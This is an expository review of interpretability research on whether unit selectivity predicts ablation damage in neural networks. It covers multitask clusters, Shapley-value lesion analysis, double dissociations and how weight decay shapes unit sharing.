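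When they ranked both layers of the digit networks together, removing the units with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, however, the rankings mostly worked as one would hope: removing high-ranked units did more harm than random removal, and removing low-ranked units did less. (An exception was the second layer of the clothing networks, where removing the units with low KL selectivity did more harm than random removal.)

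The two results are consistent because layers differ in both selectivity and importance. Second-layer units tend to carry more information about the class, but many of them duplicate one another. First-layer units carry less, but the second layer can't work without their output. Suppose two first-layer units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and ablating them causes 10 and 12 points of damage, while two second-layer units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them causes 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, ablating the more selective unit does more damage, yet the rank correlation between selectivity and damage across all four units is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

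It can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each layer, it was still negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Batch normalization may be part of the reason. Their image networks used it, and Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity predicted damage much less clearly in networks trained with it, as well as in networks with sigmoid units, whose activity levels off at 0 and 1. Morcos and colleagues also removed units one at a time, while Amjad and colleagues removed growing groups because single ablations often had too little effect to compare.

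### Training for and against selectivity

Ablation reveals what a finished network loses without a unit. It can't reveal whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with them in place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this by changing the loss during training:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean class selectivity index)

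A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The experiment used 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. The selectivity calculation excluded the output layer, since a classifier's outputs have to be selective.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%.

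A network could in principle have a low penalty and still carry a class signal spread over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sum in each layer. That sum's selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed.

Image classifiers therefore don't need much selectivity in single units to perform well. But training with the penalty produces a different solution from normal training, and a normally trained network may still depend on its selective units. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it also can't show whether particular classes came to depend on fewer or more units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue more generally in their position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that researchers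 too often assume a striking property of a single neuron matters to the network without testing it.

Selective units might also matter most early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked 50-layer networks over 90 epochs (complete passes through the ImageNet training data). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers. At several points in training, the researchers removed progressively more units, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this generally did more damage in the first few epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of these three blocks.

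They also penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, using α = −20. Networks penalised from the start learned much less well, while those penalised from the end of the first epoch did nearly as well as networks without the penalty. The first epoch is evidently a sensitive period, but the lack of selectivity may not be the only cause of the harm. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs was also harmful, so any strong disturbance at that stage might have a similar effect.

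Selectivity mostly failed to predict damage. At every stage of training, removing random units from the early and middle layers did more harm than removing the most selective ones. The most selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last block. One would expect class selectivity to be useful there, because the next step is to output the class. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in a parity network, where the layers near the output have to represent the answer, not the subtask.

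### Adding the unit's mean activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether selectivity predicts damage better when combined with a unit's mean activity. For each image class, they sorted the units of a layer into a four-by-four grid by selectivity for that class and by mean activity. Every cell held the same number of units, so none could do more damage just by being larger. They zeroed the units in one cell at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of three other image networks.

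Removing the cell with the highest selectivity and activity did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet, removing it usually did far more damage than removing the cells next to it, although the amount depended on the class and the layer. Removing this cell from one layer lowered the rank of the correct answer "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while no removal lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60. Other cells also mattered in two of the networks, and in one of these, very active units were important whether or not they were selective.

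Hayne and colleagues measured selectivity as a unit's mean activity on the target class minus its mean activity on other classes. Their activity measure was in effect the sum of the same two means, so adding the two measures gives twice the unit's mean activity on the target class. The most damaging cell therefore contained the units that responded most strongly to that class. The damage formula for a linear output predicts roughly this pattern, but the class selectivity index does not show it because the index is a ratio.

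Hayne and colleagues also trained a probe on each cell to recognise the target class. Probes were accurate on cells that were much more active for other classes, because low activity indicated the target class. But removing those cells had no effect on the network's ability to identify the target class. So it mattered in practice whether a cell was on only for the target class or off only for it, a difference that mutual information does not capture.

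The published damage scores cover only images of the target class, so they show which units that class depends on, but not whether other classes depend on them too. Ablating a group of units that responds strongly to bookcases might damage performance on other classes just as much.

### Groups of units in multitask networks

The best-known case of selectivity predicting damage comes from recurrent networks that Guangyu Robert Yang and others in Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University trained on 20 cognitive tasks at once. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) describes the work. Some tasks required a response towards a stimulus, while "anti" tasks required a response in the opposite direction. Others required the network to choose the stronger of two stimuli or to remember a stimulus during a delay. The main networks had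 256 units, whose activity was never negative.

The procedure had three steps:

1. Compute each unit's task variance on all 20 tasks, and divide by the unit's highest value so that units are comparable.
2. Sort units with similar profiles into clusters. In the network that the group analysed most closely, there were about 15.
3. Silence one cluster at a time and measure the change in performance on every task.

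The damage matched the activity well. One cluster was specialised for the anti tasks. Two others served decisions about stimuli, one for each of the network's two input channels. Another was active in both immediate comparisons and comparisons across a delay, which suggests that the network used the same units for a process common to both. The clusters were dedicated to processes shared by several related tasks rather than to single tasks.

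This design avoids two problems in the image studies by measuring damage separately for every task and removing similar units together, so that one can't compensate for the loss of another. But the result holds for the clusters, not necessarily for each unit in them. In the four-unit network, units 1 and 4 have identical task-variance profiles after scaling, so this method would put them in the same cluster. Silencing that cluster would damage only subtask A, as expected from its activity, even though unit 4 contributes nothing.

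Later studies of multitask networks have also silenced clusters. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that silencing a cluster with high variance in anti tasks barely changed the network's activity patterns in tasks that required a response towards the stimulus. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* used units that send brief pulses, as biological neurons do, and tested networks with one cluster silenced and with only one cluster working. A cluster could play quite different roles in two versions of the same task that differed only in the type of input. A subtask given a single column in a damage table may therefore involve two different mechanisms.

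Selectivity also predicted damage in networks trained on arithmetic. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add three-digit numbers. Some sums require carrying a one and others don't, so the task divides naturally into cases. Kruthoff selected the hidden units in the final MLP block that were more active on sums with a carry than on sums without. In the model he studied most closely, these were about 86 of the block's 128 units.

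After these units were zeroed, the network got every sum with a carry wrong but still got every sum without one right. As expected, adding the missing carried 1 corrected the wrong answers. For example, the network would answer 152 + 271 with 323 instead of 423. So the ablation removed the carrying step and left the addition of the separate digits intact.

It is less clear how much of this damage depended on choosing units by their activity. Kruthoff also zeroed the entire final MLP in six trained networks. Average accuracy fell to 14% or less on digits that needed a carried one and stayed at 89% or more on the other digits. The block as a whole was therefore largely responsible for carrying, and removing almost any large set of its units might have done similar damage. Since the selected units made up two thirds of the block, the most useful controls would be to remove 86 units at random,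 or only the 42 that the activity test rejected.

The result is also only half of a double dissociation. The ablation impaired carrying and spared plain addition. One wouldn't expect to find units whose loss does the opposite, because a network that can't add the digits can't produce a correct sum with a carry.

### Contrast localizers in language models

A test on much larger models gave evidence against selectivity as a predictor of damage. Neuroscientists use a contrast localizer to find specialised brain regions. They record activity during two conditions that differ mainly in the ability of interest, then look for where activity differs most. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights.

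For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they contrasted ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activity by this test and measured the change in accuracy on three benchmarks for each ability. As controls, they zeroed the least active 1% and a random 1%, drawn 15 times.

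Removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than both controls, which were removing the least active units and removing random units, on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the most active or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units chosen for mathematics lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen for theory of mind.

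The choice of stimuli may explain part of this failure. A unit essential for all arithmetic would respond similarly to easy and hard sums, so the contrast would miss it. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of stimuli, including multiplication, division and logic puzzles.

The choice of units also matters. Jamaa and colleagues treated the outputs of whole transformer blocks as units, rather than the hidden units inside an MLP. Block outputs can be negative, so a unit with a low value, unlike an inactive ReLU unit, may be sending a strong signal that later blocks rely on. The damage from ablating the "least active" units is therefore less paradoxical than it sounds, but it still counts against using this kind of localizer to find the units that an ability depends on.

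### Which conditions separate success from failure?

The experiments differ in whether they removed single units or groups, in how they scored the damage, and in what kind of activity the units could have:

| Study | Removed | Damage scored on | Type of unit | Did selectivity predict damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | single units | all classes together | ReLU | no, or negatively |
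| Zhou and colleagues | single units | worst-hit class | ReLU | weakly |
| Amjad and colleagues | groups within a layer | all classes together | ReLU | mostly yes |
| Amjad and colleagues | groups within a layer | all classes together | sigmoid | weakly |
| Ranadive and colleagues | groups within a block of layers | all classes together | ReLU | only near the output |
| Hayne and colleagues | groups within a layer | target class | mostly ReLU | yes, with mean activity |
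| Wang's group | clusters | each task | never negative | yes |
| Kruthoff | a group within a layer | each kind of sum | ReLU | yes |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 1% of units | each benchmark | can be negative | no |

Removing neurons in groups helps, because removing a single neuron often does too little damage for any measure to predict. But group removal isn't enough to make selectivity a good predictor, since Ranadive et al. and Jamaa et al. both used it and got mostly negative results. Scoring each subtask separately is essential for identifying dedicated units, but the failure in language models shows that it isn't enough to predict damage either.

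The evidence is strongest for the effect of the activation function, because two studies compared different functions on the same problems. Amjad and colleagues found a clearer relationship between selectivity and damage with ReLU units than with sigmoid units. Saha and colleagues found a double dissociation with softplus units but not with tanh units. In both comparisons, selectivity predicted damage better for units whose activity has no upper limit.

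No comparable experiment isolates the effect of removing units in groups or of scoring subtasks separately. The successful multitask studies did both, but also used smaller networks and more clearly defined subtasks than the test on language models. A CMSP network would let researchers change one condition at a time. They could choose units by their selectivity for one family of subtasks, remove them individually and then together, and compare the damage to each family with the damage from removing random groups of the same size and mean activity.

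## What does ablating one unit at a time miss?

Ablating a single unit measures what the network loses while every other unit is still working. If two units serve the same function, the network can perform just as well without either one, so neither seems to matter. This redundancy is the main reason to ablate units in combination.

### Two copies of the same unit

In the four-unit network from earlier, unit 2 is the only unit dedicated to subtask B. Suppose we add an exact copy of it, and count the network's answer as 1 if the output is above zero and −1 otherwise:

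| Units removed | Output on B+ | Output on B− | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | −1 | 100% |
| unit 2 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| the copy | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| both | −1 | −1 | 50% |

Column B of this network's damage table is all zeros, although the network needs at least one of these two units to do B. If someone deleted every unit with zero damage, the network could no longer do B.

Redundancy can also make a shared unit look dedicated. Suppose unit 1 in the original network had an activity of 2 on B+ as well as on A+. Ablating it would lower the score on A by 50 points but leave B unchanged, because unit 2 can still handle B without it. Unit 1 would then look like a dedicated A unit, even though it could handle B on its own if unit 2 were missing.

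Single ablations can also overstate the damage. Suppose unit 2 and its copy each have an outgoing weight of 0.5, so that the output on B+ is 1, as before. Removing either one lowers that output to 0, which counts as −1 and is wrong. Each ablation lowers the score by 50 points, and so does removing both. The two single losses add up to 100 points, twice the loss from removing both units.

Testing every pair of units would catch both errors here, but it would miss a job that any one of three units can do. A network with 256 hidden units has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples.

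### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Applied to a network, it works like this. Remove all the units, then put them back one at a time in random order, and note how much the score changes when unit i returns. The Shapley value of unit i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

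φᵢ = average over orders of [v(units before i, plus i) − v(units before i)]

Here v(S) is the score when only the units in S are working.

For unit 2 and its copy, with the other units left in place, there are two orders. Whichever unit returns first raises accuracy on B from 50% to 100%, and the second adds nothing. Each unit is first in one of the two orders, so each gets (50 + 0)/2 = 25 points. Treating all five units as removable gives the same result, because the other three never affect accuracy on B:

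| Unit | Damage when ablated alone (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 25 |
| Copy of unit 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 25 |
| Unit 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The damage from ablating unit i alone equals the change from restoring i last. The Shapley value averages the change from restoring i over every order in which the n units can be restored. Unit i comes last in 1/n of those orders, so the single ablation has a weight of 1/n in the average. The remaining weight is on changes measured while other units are also missing.

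The Shapley values of all the units add up to the difference between the intact network's score and its score with every unit removed. The effects of removing units one at a time need not add up to this difference, as the two versions of the duplicated unit showed. Fakhar and colleagues compare the units to players in an orchestra. Losing one violinist hardly matters because the other string players cover the part, but losing the whole string section does matter. Each string player therefore has a small Shapley value, while the section as a whole has a large one.

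The Shapley value does not distinguish two units that can replace each other from two units that need each other. In the version with outgoing weights of 0.5, the first unit restored adds nothing and the second adds 50 points, so each again gets 25. To tell these cases apart, one can take what the pair contributes together and subtract what each unit contributes when the other is missing. This gives 50 − 50 − 50 = −50 for the full-strength copies, where the negative result indicates redundancy, and 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 for the half-strength ones.

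### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced it with an evolutionary algorithm, which adds and removes nodes and connections as well as adjusting weights. The network had 19 nodes and 51 connections. Twelve nodes were inputs, which received a compressed version of the screen, and six were outputs, one for each available action. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for choosing actions at random and 175 for the same network with noise as its input. (People average about 1,650, so it was not a good player.)

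Fakhar and Hilgetag first lesioned every node and connection one at a time, and ran 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. To estimate the Shapley values, they drew 1,000 random orders, which gave about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

Most single-node lesions made little difference. Lesioning two of the input nodes did the most harm, and lesioning node 0, the output for "no action", seemed harmless even though it removed all 11 of the node's connections. But cutting only one of those 11, the connection from node 0 to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion. Node 0 also ranked first among all the nodes by Shapley value.

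The explanation involves two connections. One input node, labelled −4, excites node 0, and node 0's connection to itself suppresses that excitation. Without the suppression, "no action" wins too often and the player stands still:

| Self-connection | Input from node −4 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | normal |
| cut | intact | mostly "no action" |
| intact | cut | normal |
| cut | cut | normal |

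Cutting the input as well repairs the damage from cutting the self-connection. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect and first described it in cats. Cutting only the self-connection loses D points, where D is the loss in the second row, and cutting only the input loses none. If these are the only two connections that can be removed, their Shapley values are D/2 for the self-connection and −D/2 for the input. The input's value is negative because it does harm whenever the self-connection is missing. Cutting one connection at a time can't show this. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a positive value for the self-connection and a negative one for the input in the full analysis.

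They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the nodes' activities. Lesions that changed them more tended to do more damage, which seems to support the ranking from single lesions. But the size of these changes was unrelated to the Shapley values, so checking the ranking against the network's activity would have given false reassurance.

Whether the single lesion of node 0 was misleading depends on the question. It correctly showed that node 0 can be deleted from the intact network. The Shapley value instead averages over networks that are missing about half their parts, which never occur in normal play. The two connections also don't fully explain why node 0 ranked first. Lesioning the whole node removes both at once, which is harmless according to the table above, so the high rank must come from combinations that involve other nodes.

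The study analysed one network, the best of 32, using a single score for a single task, so it can't show whether any node was dedicated or shared. That would take a separate Shapley value for each subtask, as in the small table above. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest something similar, dividing the behaviour into components and computing each node's contribution to each one.

### Which combinations still work?

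Nam and colleagues approached combinations from the other end in their animal network, with its 36 tasks and 24 task units. A mask is a list of which of those units to keep and which to zero. An ordinary ablation study asks how well the network does with a given mask. They asked which masks are likely, given that the network did well:

P(mask | task, correct) = odds(mask) / (sum of the odds of all masks)

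The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the network's score on the task with that mask. The score is the square root of sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of an animal's real features that the network predicts, and specificity is the share of absent features that it leaves out. Most of the 2,896 features are absent for any one animal, so a network that always answered "no" would have high accuracy but a score of zero. Weighting by odds favors good masks more than weighting by the score itself would. A mask that scores 95% gets 19 times the weight of one that scores 50%, instead of 1.9 times.

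If q is the probability that a successful mask keeps a unit, the unit's importance for the task is

importance = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Successful masks keep a unit that makes no difference half the time, so q = 0.5 and its importance is 0. Importance rises to about 0.53 at q = 0.9, and to 1 if every successful mask keeps the unit. A unit that must be zeroed for the network to succeed also has an importance of 1, so the measure does not show whether a unit helps or harms the network.

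This method detects both unit 2 and its copy. Three of the four masks work on B: keep both units, keep only the first, or keep only the second. If those three are equally likely and the fourth has no weight, each unit is kept two times in three, which gives it an importance of about 0.08. That is small, but ablating one unit at a time gives each an importance of zero.

Across ten networks trained from different seeds, the correlation between a unit's activity on a task and its importance for that task was 0.661. Part of this correlation is automatic, since zeroing a nearly inactive unit changes almost nothing. Many units were highly active on tasks for which they had little importance. Activity was a better guide to how many units a task relied on than to which ones. The correlation between a task's total activity and the total importance of its units was 0.922.

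The similarity of two tasks' activity patterns also only partly predicted whether the same masks would help or hurt both tasks. These two measures of task similarity had a correlation of 0.50.

### Many weak clues

As reported earlier, knowing whether one unit was kept or zeroed reduced uncertainty about the task by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by about 83%. It would be natural to conclude that the units interact strongly, so that each one's role depends on the state of the others. But when Nam and colleagues measured interactions directly, they found few:

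interaction share = 1 − H(whole mask) / (sum of H for each unit)

Both entropies are for successful masks on a single task. If each unit's state were independent of the others', the entropy of the whole mask would equal the sum of the individual units' entropies, and the share would be zero. The average share was 4.62%.

The two results are compatible because they concern different things. The 4% and 83% figures come from comparing masks between tasks, and the 4.62% from comparing units within one task. Imagine guessing an animal from 24 yes-or-no clues. Each clue rules out only a few possibilities, but together they nearly settle the matter, and no clue has to change the meaning of another. The numbers fit this picture: 24 units at 4.21% each come to about 101%, more than enough to account for 82.6% without any interactions. (The total can exceed the whole because clues overlap.)

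Nam and colleagues describe the task representations as "predominantly modular" because the interaction share is low. "Modular" here means that units contribute independently of one another, not that each task has its own units.

A layer with an average interaction share of only 4.62% could still contain many redundant units. For unit 2 and its copy alone, the entropy of the whole mask is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and their separate entropies sum to about 1.84 bits, so the interaction share is 13.7%. If a layer of 24 units contained four such pairs and 16 units irrelevant to the task, the share would be about 4.3%, yet single ablations would miss all eight redundant units, a third of the layer. The low share does make anything like the tangle around node 0 unlikely to be common in this layer.

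Training order seems to have influenced how many units each task used. Tasks learned later tended to rely on fewer units, with a rank correlation of 0.746 between the order of learning and the summed entropy of the units. Nam and colleagues had predicted this. During training, they included a null task, in which all 24 units receive no input and the correct output is nothing. Learning the first real tasks requires moving many units away from that state, while later tasks can be learned through small changes to existing patterns.

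All of this concerns one unusual layer, whose 24 units receive only the task label. Each unit therefore has one fixed activity per task, whichever animal the network is given. Task variance is zero for every unit, so fractional task variance would be undefined. Nam and colleagues chose a network with an explicit task layer to test the method where they knew what the units represented. Interactions might be stronger in the two 64-unit layers they left intact, which represent the animal and combine it with the task. A CMSP network has no separate task layer, and its hidden units can receive control bits and task bits together.

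### From double dissociation to modules

Neuropsychologists prefer double dissociations to single ones as evidence of separate modules, because in a single dissociation one ability may just be more demanding than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, though both depend on the same knee. If a second injury prevented walking but spared running, the greater demands of running could not explain both cases.

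Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading disorders who fit the pattern. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word. This matters because damage to a single shared resource can produce a weaker pattern, in which each patient is better at a different task but one patient outperforms the other on both. For example, mild damage might leave accuracy at 60% on task A and 90% on task B, while severe damage leaves it at 40% on A and 10% on B, even though the patients differ only in the amount of damage.

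Two subtasks can show a perfect double dissociation even when they share their most important units. In the second hand-built parity network, ablating a first-layer unit for one of A's bits lowers the score on A by 50 points and leaves B unchanged, and ablating one for B's bits does the reverse. Yet both subtasks depend on the same three counting units. The double dissociation correctly identifies two dedicated units, but it doesn't show that A and B are separate throughout the network.

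### Plaut's network and the replies

The best-known counterexample is a network that David Plaut and Tim Shallice built, which learned to read 40 words. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut examined the effects of damaging it. The network mapped 32 letter units to 98 units for features of meaning, and then to 61 units for sounds, with layers of ten hidden units in between. Ten more "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and shifted an approximate pattern of activity towards the exact meaning of a learned word.

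Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. No part of the network was reserved for either kind. Concrete words had more features of meaning, which the clean-up units could use to repair a poor signal from the letters. Abstract words had fewer features and depended more on a good initial signal. Plaut and Shallice built this difference into the word meanings by hand, based on earlier theories. The network therefore shows that such a mechanism can produce a double dissociation, but not that it caused the one in patients.

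Bullinaria replied that the disagreement was largely about the word "module". The two damaged sites contribute in different degrees to the two kinds of word, so it isn't surprising that damaging them has opposite effects, and someone could reasonably call them modules of some sort. This dispute matters less for the study of single units than for theories of the mind. Plaut removed connections at two stages of processing. The result is a reason not to assume that a site is dedicated to concrete words just because damaging it impairs them more, but it doesn't show how many units, if any, were dedicated to one kind of word.

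A more serious objection is that double dissociations may depend on network size. In an early co-written paper, Chater had argued that a fully distributed system, one without separable parts, can produce them. But when he and Bullinaria later trained networks on regular rules with some exceptions, the double dissociations disappeared in larger networks. Damage made these networks lose the exceptions first, whether it removed units, removed connections or weakened all the weights.

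Bullinaria explained the change by comparing each hidden unit's contribution to an output with the total input to that output. With 30 hidden units, many individual contributions were larger than the total, because contributions of opposite sign nearly cancelled. Removing one of these units could flip the answer in either direction. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large. He advised using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs, so that single units don't act as modules.

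This advice makes sense for modelling a brain. But for someone who wants to know what the units of a small network do, a unit whose removal flips the answers on one subtask and spares another is what they are looking for, not an artefact. Bullinaria's argument implies that a wider network trained on the same problem may not have such a unit.

Bullinaria also found an exception to his rule. When irregular items were about 30 times as common as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed the regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. The right amounts of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections, could then produce a true double dissociation in a single distributed network. This took careful balancing, but he notes that irregular words in real languages tend to be common.

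### Picking two cases out of many

Some double dissociations may come from selecting extreme cases. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the two tails of a bell curve. For example, suppose random lesions lower performance by 20 points on average on each of two subtasks, A and B, with independent standard deviations of 5 points. Among 1,000 lesions, about 17 will damage A by at least 15 points more than B, and about 17 will do the opposite. Reporting only one lesion of each kind would look like convincing evidence of a double dissociation.

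Malharin and colleagues found that damage to the same set of connections could impair either abstract or concrete words more. They simplified Plaut's design to 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to each other. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage it hurt concrete words more in some copies. Cutting connections among the meaning units led only to deficits for concrete words.

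They counted a copy as having a disproportionate deficit if its error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference. With 100 copies scattered around the line of equal impairment, a few should fall on the unusual side. Those few are enough to undermine an inference from two selected patients, a concern Plaut had already raised about single-case studies. The one-sided result for the meaning connections is more informative because it is a consistent difference between two sites across 100 copies.

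The objection is weaker against single-unit ablation. A patient's lesion can't be repeated, but a researcher can ablate the same unit again and test the network on new inputs. If the ablation still damages A and spares B, the result reflects the unit rather than an unlucky choice of test. But a network of 256 units offers many chances to find one unusual unit of each kind, so two striking examples are little evidence of how the other 254 work. To learn that, researchers need the whole distribution of damage profiles.

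Chater concluded that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence.

### Transistors that seem to belong to one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a system whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, with its 3,510 transistors. The three "behaviours" were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

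| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 |
| two | 200 |
| one | 186 |
| none | about 1,560 |

The 186 transistors in the third row carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and no engineer designed any of them for a particular game. Removing one stops a game that needs its operation to start up. The transistors therefore look like dedicated units, and one that stops only Donkey Kong would form a double dissociation with one that stops only Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading".

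Activity was also misleading. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors that switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the ones they examined was directly involved in setting that brightness.

The lesions correctly showed that Donkey Kong can't start without those transistors. They didn't show that the transistors are dedicated to Donkey Kong, because the result depends on which games are tested. A fourth game might need the same operation, which would move the transistor from the third row of the table to the second. Adding a game could also make some of the 1,560 apparently useless transistors look essential. The method of ablation may matter too, since forcing a transistor on sends a false signal to the rest of the chip, much like setting a unit's activity to a value it would not normally take.

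Toy networks have an advantage here because they have no untested subtasks that could change the result. But knowing every subtask still doesn't tell us which operations the network performs. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could run one operation repeatedly, such as the same sum at every step. In a parity network, we can do the equivalent by holding the subtask fixed and varying only how many of its relevant bits are on. In the second hand-built network, ablating counting unit R then causes errors only when all three bits are on, whichever subtask is active. This identifies R's role far better than the finding that ablating it damages A, B and C equally.

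## What makes a trained network share its units or dedicate them?

The two hand-built parity networks show that separate units and shared units can produce the same correct answers, so an ordinary training loss favours neither arrangement. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* makes the same point about networks in general, stating that there is no explicit pressure to divide functions between groups of units, apart from the learning algorithm's interaction with the data.

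However, the starting weights make some sharing the default. If each subtask has its own outputs, training begins with small random weights from every unit to every output. A unit becomes dedicated only if its weights to all the other subtasks' outputs shrink almost to zero, and training changes a weight only when that lowers the loss. Something else is usually needed to shrink those weights, and the best-studied candidate is a penalty on the weights.

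### Weight decay favours shared units

Weight decay, the most common penalty, adds (λ/2) × (the sum of all squared weights) to the loss. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) show in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* that, in a ReLU network with several outputs, this acts as a penalty on each unit, and the total penalty is smaller when outputs share units.

Let w be the list of a unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and v the list of its outgoing weights, one for each output. The length of a list, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squares. The argument has three steps:

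1. Multiply w by a positive number c and divide v by c. The unit's activity grows by a factor of c and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, so the network computes exactly what it did before.
2. The penalty on the unit is now (λ/2)(c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c²). It is smallest when the two terms are equal, and then it comes to λ‖w‖‖v‖.
3. Rescale w to length 1 and move its size into v. The penalty is then λ‖v‖.

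So at its minimum, weight decay charges each unit for the length of its outgoing weight list. Suppose two outputs both need the same feature with a weight of 1:

| Arrangement | Outgoing weights | Sum of lengths | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dedicated units | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| One shared unit | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |

With 100 outputs, the penalty would be 100 for dedicated units and 10 for a single shared unit. Shenouda and colleagues prove more generally that if two units serve separate sets of outputs and have similar enough incoming weights, replacing them with one shared unit always lowers the loss plus the penalty. The required similarity depends on λ and the data, so the theorem doesn't imply that subtasks will share units when they need different features.

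An L1 penalty instead charges for the absolute value of each weight. The last column of the table shows that merging the two units then saves nothing on outgoing weights. (It does save a set of incoming weights, if the penalty covers those too, so L1 doesn't prevent two outputs from sharing a feature they both need.)

The two penalties differ most in how they treat weak connections. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of 1 to subtask A, and adding a weight of 0.1 to subtask B would lower the loss slightly. Under weight decay, the new weight increases the length of v from 1 to about 1.005, which adds about 0.005λ to the penalty. Under L1 it adds 0.1λ, about 20 times as much. Weight decay therefore leaves many weak connections in place, while L1 removes those that contribute little.

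Shenouda and colleagues compared the penalties in a small simulation. They used a random ReLU network with five hidden units to generate three outputs for each of 50 two-dimensional inputs. They then trained three networks with 150 hidden units each to reproduce these outputs, one with weight decay, one with an L1 penalty and one with no penalty. For the first two, they used the largest penalty that still allowed a perfect fit. After two million steps, the network with weight decay had five active units, all shared by the three outputs. The L1 network had 85 active units and little sharing, and the network without a penalty had 130 active units.

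This result fits the theory, but the problem favored a shared solution because the network that generated the data also shared its units. Each of its five units had random weights to all three outputs. A harder test would use data from a network with separate units for each output.

### Can unrelated subtasks share units under weight decay?

Subtasks with unrelated labels can share units, at least when the input is a single number. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, studied networks that fit several sets of labels on the same input points with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. When the input is one number, each ReLU unit bends the graph of every output it feeds at the same input value. They proved that removing a bend between two data points never increases the sum of squared weights. The solution with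 the smallest sum therefore bends only at the data points and joins them with straight lines. Because the outputs share the same input points, they can all use the same units, however unrelated their labels are.

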